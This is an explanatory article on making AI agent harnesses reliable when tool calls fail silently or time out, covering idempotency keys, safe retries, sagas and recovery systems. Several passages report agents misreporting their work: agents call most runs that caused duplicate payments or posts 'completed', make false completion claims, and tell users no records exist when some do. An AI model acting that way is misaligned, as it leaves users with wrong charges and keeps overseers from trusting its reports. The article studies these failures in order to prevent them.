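SilentGuard avoids most wrong answers by saying "I can't tell". On the open models' faulty runs in AgentOrchBench, 95.8% of responses were "I can't tell", and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Many of the correct answers were probably lost to a single fault, in which the service ignored the word "not". The original count was usually right in those runs, but the harness withheld it because its own test queries failed. If a quarter of all calls had a fault, SilentGuard would answer 67% of tasks, with 3.3% of its answers wrong. An unguarded agent would answer 90%, with 24.6% of its answers wrong.

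Dip and colleagues tried having the harness work out the right number another way. On the six faults it was built for, this repair gave a correct count in 57.3% of runs and a wrong one in 3.0%. They then wrote six new faults and ran 216 tasks through the harness without a model. The repairing version returned 102 wrong counts and labelled 49 of them as verified. SilentGuard returned 53 wrong counts, all from faults that its check couldn't detect.

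In those undetected faults, the service's wrong answers agree with each other. For example, if a search for "Harrow" also matches Harrow Dental, the service counts both companies as Harrow and every other supplier as not Harrow, so the two counts still add up to the total number of suppliers. An outdated copy of the consultant's calendar would probably go undetected too, because it shows Friday as empty however the harness phrases the query. The full check caught 2.8% of the false answers from a service that the researchers built to respond consistently to the harness's test queries. A harness can find such faults only by consulting a source that doesn't depend on the same data.

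The extra queries take time. With SilentGuard, a faulty run took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 seconds without a guard, and used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. On fault-free tasks, the harness sent an average of 5.2 extra queries for each filtered query, which could matter on a service with a strict rate limit or a price per call. Stopping at the first failed test reduces the extra queries on faulty results to 2.3 and still catches as many faults. It doesn't help when the result is correct, because the harness then has to run every test.

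Learned rules have a different drawback, since their false alarms distract the agent. Agents with SilentGuard succeeded on 52.5% of fault-free ToolMaze tasks, compared with 57.1% for agents with only the warnings designed by Panthi and Abdelfattah.

### When a payment depends on a lookup

Dip and colleagues tested withholding counts and lists, which only involve reading data. They list a possible check for writes, in which a later read must return what the agent wrote, but they didn't test it. Withholding can make an agent less likely to send the wrong payment, but confirming that a payment went through requires reading the record back afterward.

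For that purpose, a check becomes worthwhile at a lower level of harm than the abstentions suggest. Dip and colleagues calculated that, on the six original faults, SilentGuard beats an unguarded agent once the harm from a wrong answer exceeds about a fifth of the value of a correct one. If the assistant can't establish what the consultant owes Harrow, she has to check her accounts herself, but if the assistant pays five old invoices again, she has to get the money back from Harrow.

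The developer can extend the list of lookups that each change requires, so that the harness asks for a checked result and not merely a successful one. The right check depends on the lookup:

| Lookup | Possible silent fault | Check before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow's unpaid invoices | The service lists paid ones too | Fetch each invoice by its number and read its supplier and status |
| Earlier payments of an invoice | The service finds none, so the agent pays again | Run the same search for a payment she is known to have made |
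| Flights her ticket can change to | The service ignores the fare condition | Ask the airline to price the exact change |
| Free time on Friday | The calendar copy is out of date | Compare it with the invitations in her email |

Empty results need particular scrutiny because agents often treat "nothing found" as permission to go ahead. Li and colleagues gave agents tasks that led to an empty reply even though matching records existed. In 41% of 94 such runs, the agent told the user that there were no matches. In 11 runs, the agent retried by guessing synonyms for a term that the service had never disclosed, and none of these runs recovered. One agent dropped the filter and received 42,619,384 records.

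Repeating the search without the filter is a good test if the harness runs it, because it shows whether the service has any relevant records. The harness must not pass the unfiltered list to the model as if it answered the original question. It is better still for the developer to prevent the model from guessing, by listing the accepted values in the tool's schema. In the same study, 12 models tried to fill in a department field whose description gave only one of 18 accepted values, "executive", as an example. All 88 attempts failed, but none of 89 failed when the researchers listed the values in the schema. A developer who writes a wrapper around the accounting service can list the values for `payment_status` in one line.

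A full list of a field's allowed values doesn't help if the value the user needs isn't on it. A car-search service described its condition field as "used or new", and when users asked for certified pre-owned cars, every model searched for "used". The service returned 21 cars that looked plausible but didn't meet the request. A count check can't detect this error, because the results were correct for the search the service received. The harness has to compare the cars with what the user asked for, or show the user the search terms in the approval prompt.

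When the harness re-tests a result, it should repeat only lookups. On ToolMaze, which includes simulated bookings and payments, SilentGuard repeated an action 0.24 times per run on average, compared with 2.36 times for a harness that sent every call twice. If Harrow's invoices fail the check twice, the harness should hold all the payments, including the three that are probably due. The assistant can tell the consultant that her accounting service didn't apply the "unpaid" filter, and ask for the number of any invoice she wants to pay now. It can then look up that invoice by number, without relying on the filter.

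## Deciding whether to retry when no clear reply arrives

The consultant sends her assistant the number of a £480 Harrow invoice. The assistant confirms that the invoice is unpaid, gets her approval and asks her bank to pay it. After thirty seconds without a reply, the harness stops waiting. It is now unclear whether the payment went through. An error in the 500s can leave the same doubt.

### One timeout, three explanations

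When no reply arrives, the harness can't determine which of three cases applies. The request may have been lost before the bank acted on it. The bank may have made the payment, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be in a queue and go through later.

A careful agent would try a read-back, a separate query made after an action to see whether its effect is in the service's records. If the request is still in a queue, that can go wrong:

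| Time | What the agent does and sees | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sends the £480 payment | 0 |
| 30 s | Gets a timeout | 0 |
| 35 s | Looks for the payment and finds nothing | 0 |
| 40 s | Sends the payment again and gets a success reply | 1 |
| 90 s | Sees nothing, but the original request lands | 2 |

The bank's records were accurate at 35 seconds, and the consultant still paid £960.

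An idempotency key prevents this. It is a unique label sent with a request so that the service carries it out at most once, however often it arrives. Suppose the harness attaches the key `pay-7c1e` to both requests:

| Time | What the agent does and sees | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Sends the payment with `pay-7c1e` | 0 |
| 30 s | Gets a timeout | 0 |
| 40 s | Sends the same payment with `pay-7c1e` and gets a success reply | 1 |
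| 90 s | Sees nothing; the original lands, and the bank recognises the key and ignores it | 1 |

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set each choice an agent could make against each explanation for the timeout. For the Harrow invoice, the number of payments would be:

| Choice | Request disappeared | Reply got lost | Request still on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
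| Retry with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

They consider a retry justified only if the service guarantees that reusing the original key prevents a second effect, or if the agent has proof that the original request ended without an effect and can't take effect later. Checking the service and finding no effect doesn't prove this.

### Why checking can't guarantee a single payment

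*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that no policy based on checking alone can guarantee exactly one execution if requests can arrive late with no known limit on the delay. The proof covers actions that have a new effect each time, on services that don't accept keys.

An agent that always gets the invoice paid when the original request is lost must send the payment again at some point, say within ten minutes. If the original request is only delayed and will land after an hour, every reply and read-back in those first ten minutes is the same as if it were lost, so the agent still sends the payment again. When the original lands, the consultant has paid twice. Waiting a day before retrying doesn't help if the original can land after two days.

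An agent that never retries avoids a duplicate payment, but it leaves the invoice unpaid if the request was lost. A known time limit makes checking reliable. If the bank promises that a request takes effect within two minutes or not at all, and its records are at most one minute behind, the agent can wait three minutes from the original request, check the records once and trust the result. Li notes that few APIs document such a limit.

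With a key, the agent doesn't need to know the limit. Li also proves that if the agent resends a request with the same key until the service acknowledges it, the service executes it exactly once. The service acts on at most one copy because every copy, including the delayed original, carries the same key, and on at least one because the agent keeps sending until it gets an acknowledgement.

This proof depends on the service carrying out the request for each key at most once, returning the original result when the key arrives again, and resuming an interrupted batch where it stopped. The agent has to include the key in its first request, since it can't add one to a request it has already sent.

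### What agents did in LIMBO

Li built a test called LIMBO to see how agents handle these situations. It simulates six services: social media posts, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. Agents perform 12 kinds of task, such as charging several customers for an invoice and then emailing the finance team. The simulator can introduce 12 kinds of fault, including lost replies, late arrivals, half-finished batches and requests that the network delivers twice.

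A ledger records every effect, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. The agent can wait on a simulated clock or ask a simulated operator, who can see what happened and answers after 15 minutes. The study covered nine models and 25,930 runs.

The table shows how often agents caused a duplicate. The two weaker models are MAI-Code-1.1-Flash and GPT-5.4 mini.

| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
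|---|---|---|
| Carried out, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| Carried out, but the service returned a 500 error | 8% | 47% |
| Landed 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% | 70–71% |
| Arrived twice | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models nearly always checked whether an action had gone through before retrying it, which works when only the reply is missing. When the request took effect late, checking led them to retry too soon. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 posted a product announcement on LinkedIn and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find the announcement and posted it again. The original appeared at 90 seconds, and the agent reported the task as completed. With the same task and fault, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator and ended up with one post.

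Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for late arrivals, at 25%, while Grok 4.7 had the highest among the frontier models, at 72%. These estimates are imprecise, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that how readily a model asks for help matters. Models had almost no room to differ on double deliveries, because the agent receives an ordinary success reply and has no reason to investigate. Only a key on the first request can prevent the duplicate in that case.

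When the request had never run, the agents completed 99% of tasks and caused duplicates in only 0.6% of runs, so they weren't simply reluctant to retry or too eager. But every task ended with an instruction to perform each action exactly once, which the consultant is unlikely to add to a message about her invoice. When Li removed that instruction for six of the models, duplicates after late arrivals rose from 58% to 71%. On faults that an immediate read-back can resolve, duplicates rose from 12% to 22%, mostly because of the weaker models.

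A user would seldom learn of a duplicate from the agent. In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate, and agents reported 90% of those runs as completed.

The choice of harness made little difference. Li compared three production harnesses, GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI, with a minimal loop around the model, and their duplicate rates ranged from 26% to 30%. But when the harness automatically retried requests after timeouts and server errors, before the model saw the error, the share of runs that executed each action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Automatic retries suit lookups, but a developer should turn them off for changes that carry no key.

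### Offering a key on every write

In LIMBO's ordinary setup, only billing and one of the social platforms accept keys. For a second comparison, Li made every write that could cause a duplicate accept one, and described the new option in the tool's documentation. Agents attached keys in 98% of the runs with a fault, without any help from the harness. Duplicates fell from 28% to 4% overall:

| Fault | Duplicates with ordinary services | Duplicates with keys on every write |
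|---|---|---|
| Reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| Carried out, but returned a 500 | 21% | 6% |
| Late arrival | 61% | 9% |
| Half-finished batch | 25% | 0% |
| Double delivery | 74% | 7% |

These figures combine four models, one of them weaker, so the first column differs from the results for frontier models. When the harness also attached keys automatically, 99% of runs executed each action exactly once.

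The comparison is convincing because the tasks, models and faults stayed the same. But it simulated services that honour idempotency keys perfectly, and a developer can't add key support to another company's service, such as a bank's.

### Waiting compared with keys

A developer can make the harness wait before retrying. Li tested harnesses that held back a repeated write until a set time after the original request, allowed for any lag in the records, and then checked the records. In one experiment, every late request landed after 90 seconds. In the other, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, and half were under about six minutes.

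The table gives the share of runs with exactly one execution of each action, and the average length of a run in simulated minutes.

| Approach | Fixed 90-second delay | Long-tailed delay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides by itself | 39%, 2.9 min | 34%, 2.8 min |
| Wait 1 minute | 43%, 3.2 min | 42%, 2.9 min |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99%, 3.8 min | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99%, 6.2 min | 67%, 6.1 min |
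| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84%, 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write | 91%, 0.9 min | 92%, 0.9 min |
| Keys attached by the harness | 93%, 1.5 min | 94%, 1.5 min |

Waiting works very well when the delay is short and predictable. A two-minute wait even beat keys, because agents sometimes misused the keys. With the long-tailed delay, waiting an hour was long enough for only 82% of the delays, and a run took about 50 minutes on average. Li also tested a harness that had the exact time each late request would land, which no real harness can have. It reached 99% but needed 19.5 minutes per run.

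The 84% figure depends on the range of delays that Li chose. A developer who knew the maximum delay was two hours could have set the harness to wait that long, though this would have made it much slower. Developers usually don't know the maximum for a real service, so a longer wait lowers the risk by an unknown amount.

### When a read-back is worse than none

When records update slowly, it is harder to know how long to wait before checking them. LIMBO's email service can take two minutes to show a sent message in the Sent folder. Suppose the assistant emails the client and gets a timeout at 30 seconds. It allows for the two-minute lag and checks the folder at 150 seconds. But the service didn't send the email until 90 seconds, so the message won't appear in the folder until 210 seconds. The assistant finds nothing and sends the email again.

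When a request arrived late, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before sending it again caused a duplicate. Of these agents, 99% were using records that lag. They timed the wait from the error because they couldn't know when the request would take effect.

Lagging records also led to duplicates when only the reply was missing. Among agents that checked before retrying, 13.4% caused a duplicate when the records lagged, compared with 0.8% when they were up to date.

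Agents duplicated fewer writes when they had no way to check whether a request had taken effect. After faults in which it had, frontier models duplicated 31% of writes when the read path lagged, 28% when it was immediate and 13% when there was none. With no read path, they asked the operator in 87% of cases. That operator always knew what had happened, which a real support desk may not. The result is still a good reason to ask a person when a read-back can't show whether the request took effect.

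A harness can discourage a model from asking the operator. In one version of LIMBO, the harness told the model that it would verify the outcome before any identical retry. When requests arrived late, GPT-6 Sol then asked the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%. The harness's check couldn't detect requests in transit any better than the model's own check could.

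The tool's description should state how far behind the tool's records may be. When Li removed such statements, duplicates rose from 22% to 34%. The harness can also label an empty result "no payment visible yet" so that the model doesn't read it as "no payment made".

### Why some keys don't protect

When LIMBO's agents retried a late request with its original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. In another 56 cases, the first request had no key, and 68% of the retries caused duplicates. Two agents created a new key for the retry, one of them by adding `-retry1` to the original key, and both caused duplicates. A service compares keys, so it treats `pay-7c1e` and `pay-7c1e-retry1` as two separate payments.

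The model shouldn't have to choose which key to use. Liu and colleagues gave three GPT-5.6 models a timed-out request with a valid key and a clear explanation of the service's rules, and sometimes displayed a second, invalid key. Sol and Terra used the valid key in all 40 decisions under every wording. Luna did so in 39 of 40 when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it called it a "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, Luna used the invalid key 11 times and left the task unresolved 19 times. The test covered four simulated software tasks, with one decision each time, so it shows that labels can affect a model's decision, but not how often stray keys appear in practice.

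Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any different key the model supplies on a retry. The harness should save the key before the first request so that the key survives a crash. AWS's *Idempotency and retries* gives similar advice and warns that generating a new key when a program restarts defeats the protection against duplicates.

How the harness makes the key also matters. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, calculate it from the agent, the action, its details and a block of time. If a harness recalculated that key for a retry in the next block, it would get a different one, and the bank could pay twice. Without the time, if the consultant owed Harrow two separate payments of £480, both could get the same key and the bank would ignore the second. A random key saved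 with the approved payment avoids both problems.

Some services ignore idempotency keys. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small Llama models on 12 simulated workflows in which the service acted but its reply was lost. With keys attached to every write, the three operations that supported them had no duplicates. In five workflows without support, all 400 trials produced a duplicate. Across all 12 workflows, keys lowered the duplicate rate only from 53% to 45%. The developer therefore has to confirm in the service's documentation, and preferably in its test environment, that it enforces keys.

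Even a service that enforces keys may later delete them. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company may delete keys in version 1 of its API once they are at least 24 hours old, after which the same key creates a new request. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* says the billing company recognizes a key for 30 minutes, which is shorter than some of the delays in LIMBO. If a retry succeeded and the original request arrived two hours late, the service might already have deleted the key they share, and would charge the customer again. A time limit is therefore still needed unless the service keeps keys for longer than any request can take to arrive.

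A key can also prevent a second payment without revealing whether the first one happened. According to Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, version 1 of the API saves a 500 error and returns it each time the harness retries with the same key. Resending with that key therefore won't show whether the payment went through, and using a new key could cause a second charge. The harness has to look up the payment or wait for a notification from Stripe. Including its own reference in the original request makes the lookup easier.

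Services also signal repeated requests differently. AWS advises treating a duplicate-request error as a sign that the first attempt succeeded. A 409 from Stripe may mean the first attempt is still running, in which case the harness should wait and retry with the same key. No finished HTTP standard resolves these differences. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin's *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* was still a draft when they updated it on 22 October 2026.

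### Ruling out unsafe actions

In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) turn this reasoning into a procedure. Their software keeps a list of every situation that fits the evidence so far. It blocks any action that would add a violation, such as a duplicate payment, in even one of those situations, however unlikely. It declares the task complete only if the goal is met in all of them.

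For the Harrow payment, with a bank whose records are always current, the list would shrink like this:

| Evidence | What may have happened | Can the agent resend without a key? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Disappeared, paid or still on its way | No |
| Empty read-back straight away | Disappeared or still on its way | No |
| Empty read-back after the bank's time limit | Disappeared | Yes |

With a valid key, resending is safe in every row. To apply the procedure, the harness needs to know several facts about the service:

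- how long it remembers keys, and whether it enforces them
- whether its records show only the current state or also past attempts, and how far they lag
- how late a request can take effect
- whether a success reply means that the action is finished or only that the service received the request
- whether another action can reverse the effect
- whether it checks permission when it accepts a request or when it carries it out

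Zhu and colleagues compared four methods of choosing among the safe actions in 37 simulated cases. One method planned several steps ahead, and the other three were simpler. Each method completed 28 of the 37 cases. The planner's simulated fees were about 2% lower than those of a fixed set of rules, but it took 9.5 seconds to choose actions across all the cases, compared with 0.14 seconds for the rules. A developer can therefore start with simple rules if the harness has accurate facts about the service.

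Some cases had no safe solution. In three of them, the service offered no way to look up the outcome, and none of the four methods could confirm completion. In one of those three, the action had succeeded, but the software rightly left it unresolved because it had no way to verify the success.

A second experiment tested whether the planner's advice helps language models. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and GLM-4.7-Flash, proposed actions, and the same safety check blocked unsafe ones. They completed 9 of 58 cases when the prompt contained only the evidence, and 30 when it also contained the planner's recommended next step. Unsafe proposals fell from 317 to 123, and false claims of completion fell from 218 to 76.

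The models clearly benefited from being told what to do next. The study doesn't show that this advice had to come from a planner, because Zhu and colleagues didn't test advice from the simpler rules. The researchers also gave the software a complete list of possible outcomes for each service, including possible delays and the results of future attempts. No real bank supplies such a list, and if the list omits what happened, the safety check may allow a duplicate.

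### A procedure for the harness

Some actions are safe to repeat without any of this. If the assistant sets a calendar event to Friday at 14:00 and then does so again, the event is still on Friday at 14:00. For actions that have a new effect each time, the harness can follow this procedure after a timeout or an error in the 500s:

```
before the first request:
  save the approved details, the time and one key (if supported)

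the service enforces keys:
  resend the same details with the same key, backing off
  "still running":           wait, then use the same key
  same 500 again:            stop resending and look it up
  key close to expiring:     stop resending and look it up

the service has only a read path:
  look for the effect
  found:                     don't resend
  not found, limit known:    wait for limit + lag, look again,
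                             resend once if still absent
  not found, limit unknown:  don't resend; keep looking, then ask

the service has neither:
  don't resend; ask someone who can find out
```

A harness that retries with an idempotency key should stop well before the service may delete the key. Stripe tells developers to retry for no more than 24 hours after the original request. If the outcome is still unknown after that, they should not retry with either the old key or a new one, and should contact support if they can't establish what happened. The harness must also keep the request unchanged, because Stripe rejects a request that reuses a stored key with different details. If the consultant wants to correct the amount, the harness must first establish that the original payment failed and can no longer go through.

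When an agent can only read the service's records to see whether a request worked, checking before retrying reduces duplicates but doesn't eliminate them. Mansoor and colleagues tested this with one Gemini model on two simulated tasks. At the highest fault level, checking first reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% when activating a customer account, and from 76% to 20% when recording an invoice. In a separate comparison, agents that checked and never retried did about as well as agents that checked and retried if the request seemed not to have worked. The study is small, with 25 runs per setting in the main experiment, but its results give no reason to retry quickly.

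If the service publishes no time limit, the developer has to decide whether a repeated action or a missed one would be worse. A second email telling the client that the meeting has moved is a minor embarrassment, but with no email the client could be left waiting in Dublin on Thursday, so it makes sense to resend after a reasonable wait. A second £480 payment is harder to put right, even if Harrow will refund it, so the harness should hold the payment and ask.

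If the service offers neither an idempotency key nor a way to check whether the request took effect, the harness should send the request once and disable automatic retries. AWS recommends the same for operations such as charging a card through a service that can't recognise repeats. The person who takes over needs enough information to avoid causing a duplicate. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving them the original request, the known effects, the remaining possibilities, the unfinished work and the actions still allowed. The assistant might write: "I sent £480 to Harrow Print at 10:14, but the bank didn't confirm it. The payment may still go through. Please check with the bank before paying this invoice another way."

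The harness should also record the invoice as "payment outcome unknown" where later tasks can find it. The accounting service may still list the invoice as unpaid the next morning. If the consultant then asks the assistant in a new session to pay everything she owes Harrow, that record stops the agent from sending the £480 again.

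## Completing or undoing a task that spans several services

A task can go wrong even when every service replies clearly and does what the agent asked. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an agent booking a trip on a €1,500 budget. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, for a total of €1,600, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid €900 for a trip she isn't taking.

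The airline and the hotel had no information about the budget. A spending limit on each purchase wouldn't have helped, since both prices were below €1,500.

### Checking the total before paying

Booking the hotel first would have prevented the loss. The agent could then have looked up the flight's price, seen that the total was too high and cancelled the hotel. An agent that buys the flight first has to find a room for €600 or lose the fare.

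Working in sequence takes longer. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) measured this in *Tracking State Footprints* with agents updating a shared codebase. One plan ran more steps in parallel and cut the time by about 40%, but the agents overwrote each other's work or relied on code that another agent had deleted. A corrected plan that ran only the conflicting steps in sequence succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as running every step in sequence.

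The agent keeps more of the speed if it starts with quotes, which are read-only requests for a price. It can request both prices at once, add them up and stop before it buys anything. The fare might rise before the agent pays, so the harness should check it again or send a maximum price if the airline accepts one.

An expiring hold removes that risk. The airline sets aside a seat at €900 until, say, 18:00, and the hotel does the same with a room. If the total is too high, the agent releases both. Some tasks allow neither quotes nor holds. For example, an agent haggling over a used car can't find out what the seller will accept without making an offer.

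### Eight anomalies

Trofimov and Novikov describe eight anomalies, which are patterns in which the actions that took effect don't fit the way the task ended.

| Group | Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting under uncertainty | Duplicated effect | The agent gets no reply, pays an invoice again and pays twice |
| | Missing effect | The agent completes an order on the assumption that an unconfirmed payment went through, but it didn't |
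| | Orphaned compensation | The agent requests a refund for a payment that may never have happened |
| Effects that outlive an abandoned task | Residue | A non-refundable ticket remains after the agent abandons the trip |
| | Premature effect | A job offer goes out before approval, and the manager then says no |
| | Contaminated plan | Invitations name a room that the agent reserved under a different plan and later released |
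| Collisions with other actors | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of the same file |
| | Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer before the agent withdraws it |

When an action's outcome is unknown, a harness can repeat the action, carry on as if it had worked, or try to reverse it. Each can produce a different anomaly. A refund tool can avoid the orphaned refund by looking up the original payment itself and refunding only what it finds.

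The list leaves out planning mistakes, such as booking the wrong city, and tools that their developers wrongly describe as reversible. Trofimov and Novikov don't claim the list is complete, because people outside the task can react in any number of ways.

### What a harness can't guarantee

Many services offer no holds, idempotency keys or reliable status lookups. Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits on what a harness can guarantee with such services. They derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later work.

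When a reply is unclear, the harness has no safe way to finish the task. Besides the three risky responses to an unknown outcome, it can drop the task, but a payment may remain in place. Waiting avoids all of these risks but leaves the task unfinished.

There is no general way to repair a conflict between irreversible actions. If the consultant's assistant and a colleague's assistant each email the client a different new meeting time, neither can take its message back. The company has to prevent such conflicts, for example by letting only one assistant write to the client.

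A harness also can't reverse what other people do in response to an action. If the client reads that the meeting is on Friday and gives Thursday's slot to someone else, a correction from the assistant won't bring the slot back. The only protection is to keep the client from seeing the change until it is final.

A harness can't make several irreversible actions in different services succeed or fail together. If a trip needs a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable ferry, the agent has to buy one of them first. If the other purchase then fails permanently, the user is left with a non-refundable ticket for only part of the trip. Avoiding this requires the services to guarantee beforehand that they will complete the purchase when asked.

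### Sagas and compensation

The usual way to recover from a half-finished task is a saga, a pattern that the database researchers Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987. A saga breaks a long transaction into smaller ones that each take effect on their own, and gives each a compensation, a second action meant to reverse it (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, 2026). If a later step fails permanently, the software runs the compensations for the finished steps, starting with the most recent.

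The consultant's errand could look like this as a saga:

| Step | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Move the meeting to Friday | Move it back to Thursday | The client has seen two changes |
| 2. Change the flight for £35 | Change it back | She has paid two fees |
| 3. Update her calendar | Restore the old entry | Nothing that matters |
| 4. Email the client | Send a correction | The client has read the first email |

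Suppose the airline rejects step 2 because someone has taken the last seat. The harness's log lists only step 1 as finished. The agent should look for another Friday flight before it undoes anything. If there isn't one, the harness moves the meeting back to Thursday, provided the slot is still free.

If step 2 times out, the harness has to determine the outcome of the flight change before moving the meeting back. If it moved the meeting back straight away and the flight change then went through, the consultant would have a Thursday meeting and a Friday flight.

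Undoing steps in reverse order protects those that depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent that has reserved a room and sent invitations naming it should withdraw the invitations before it releases the room.

Zhu and colleagues treat a compensation as an action in its own right, which needs permission and can itself fail or end with an unknown outcome. The harness can follow this procedure:

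```
before each step:    save its details and how to undo it
after each step:     save the reply, including any booking number
a step fails:        look for an alternative
no alternative:      undo the finished steps, latest first
an unknown outcome:  settle it before undoing that step
an undo fails:       stop, and tell the user what remains
```

A refund should have its own idempotency key, like a payment. Before the task starts, the harness should also check that its token will let it cancel what it books. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) proposes writing the compensating action into the token that permits the original one. An airline, for example, would then let the agent cancel any booking it had allowed the agent to make. The paper doesn't test the idea, and services would have to support the new tokens.

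### Why a refund doesn't restore the earlier state

Research on automated planning calls an action reversible if some sequence of later actions can restore the state before it (*POLAR*, 2026). Few of the actions in this kind of task are reversible in this sense. If the agent cancels a €700 hotel booking, the refund may take days and exclude a fee, and rebooking the same room may cost €800. Sending an email is completely irreversible once someone has read it, even if the agent can delete it from the recipient's inbox.

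Stopping a task for a good reason can also lose the user money. In an example from Bhatia and Neuman, an agent pays a holding deposit on a rental flat. The letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor blocks the demand and ends the task, as its developers intended, so the user forfeits the deposit. A person in the same position could have negotiated, or decided the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

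If a suspicious request appears after an agent has done something irreversible, the harness should therefore block the request but pause and ask the user before abandoning the task. Bhatia and Neuman also hypothesize, without data, that easy, reliable recovery would tempt developers to weaken the checks that come before an action.

### RAC, Atomix and Cordon

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found more on storing and retrieving an agent's state than on recovering it. Three recent systems attempt recovery, and they differ mainly in how much they hold back before a task is complete.

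RAC, the system that Perera and colleagues built, logs each tool call and lets it take effect immediately. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the fault looks temporary, then uses a language model to find an alternative tool. If that fails too, RAC reverses every finished action, latest first, and gives the agent a summary. A developer can specify which tool reverses which, or the tool's publisher can add this to its MCP description. If neither has done so, a language model chooses the reversing tool.

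On simulated airline tasks, agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 97% of the time with RAC and 82% without it. On telecom tasks, the rates were 99% and 45%. These scores count a justified handover to a person as a success. In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking was set to fail every time, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With RAC, Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in two of three runs, and GPT-5.4, a stronger model, did it in none of three. Perera and colleagues attribute the drop to hallucinations. A language model chose the cancellation tools in these runs, so declaring them in advance might have helped, but the paper gives no result for that.

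RAC also assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects. This prevents false alarms about harmless actions, such as printing text to a screen, but it means RAC treats sending an email as harmless too.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sorts actions by whether software can reverse or delay them. A reservation that the agent can cancel takes effect at once. An email or a bank transfer goes into a queue, and the agent receives a reply saying it is queued. Atomix releases the action only when the related steps are complete and no earlier work on the same records can still arrive. If a record has changed since the agent read it, Atomix abandons the attempt and starts again from the new data.

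In tests with a real mail and message receiver, Atomix's gate let no emails out in the 500 runs where the email should not have been sent. A plain saga sent 400, because it acts first and compensates later. Every method sent all 500 emails that should have gone out. However, Atomix depends on the developer's labels, and with the wrong label on the email tool, it sent 300 of the 500 unwanted emails.

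Mohammadi and colleagues also made 30% of tool calls fail on simulated shop tasks. Agents using Atomix finished 57% of tasks without leaving duplicates or other leftover effects, compared with 7% for a saga. A method that restores the agent's saved state and replays its steps reached 53%, but 30 tasks are too few to distinguish this result from Atomix's. In another test, four agents tried to cancel or alter the same orders. Atomix had no conflicts in 100 runs, whereas uncoordinated agents averaged about five per run.

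*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back the most, making file changes in a temporary copy and putting messages and other external actions in an outbox. It then checks the task as a whole, including how earlier results shaped later actions. If the task passes, it applies the file changes and carries out the actions in the outbox; otherwise it discards both.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that each contained a prohibited action, such as sending out a summary based on a secret key. Cordon stopped all 45 in time, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built these workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, and the test measures security more than the handling of half-finished bookings. In 15 rollback trials involving only local files, Cordon left no stray changes and the work could resume every time. Once the outbox has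 released a message, Cordon can only record it for someone to deal with.

Trofimov and Novikov compared the three designs against their list. The table shows what each system is designed to cover under its own assumptions, not necessarily what its tests proved.

| | RAC | Atomix | Cordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays | Nothing | Irreversible actions and some local changes | External actions and local changes |
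| Records | Each call and its result | What each step read and changed | How results led to later actions |
| Reverses | Finished actions with a known compensation | Finished reversible actions | Local changes, by discarding the copy |
| Covers | None fully | Residue, premature effects, contaminated plans | Residue |
| Partly covers | Residue | Duplicates, orphaned compensations, conflicts | Duplicates, orphaned compensations, premature effects |
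| Leaves open | The other seven | Missing effects, phantom compensations | Missing effects, contaminated plans, conflicts, phantom compensations |

The evidence on crashes is limited. According to *Janus* (2026), the Atomix tests stopped the software at chosen points within a single process, and the Cordon tests checked only whether work could resume after a rollback. A harness that crashes after releasing one of two irreversible actions could still leave a task half done.

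None of the three would have saved the €900 on its own. RAC would have bought the flight and then failed to get the money back. Atomix or Cordon could have held the purchase at the gate or in the outbox, but a held purchase doesn't return a price, so the harness would still have needed a quote to check the budget.

### What MCP tools declare

All of these methods depend on knowing which actions a service can reverse. MCP has four standard hints that a publisher can use to indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. The hints are optional, and the protocol does not enforce them.

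Trofimov and Novikov surveyed how publishers use them, starting from a copy of the official MCP registry dated 27 July 2026. They requested a tool list from 9,234 remote servers, and 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They didn't call any of the tools, so the census doesn't show whether the tools behave as their publishers declare.

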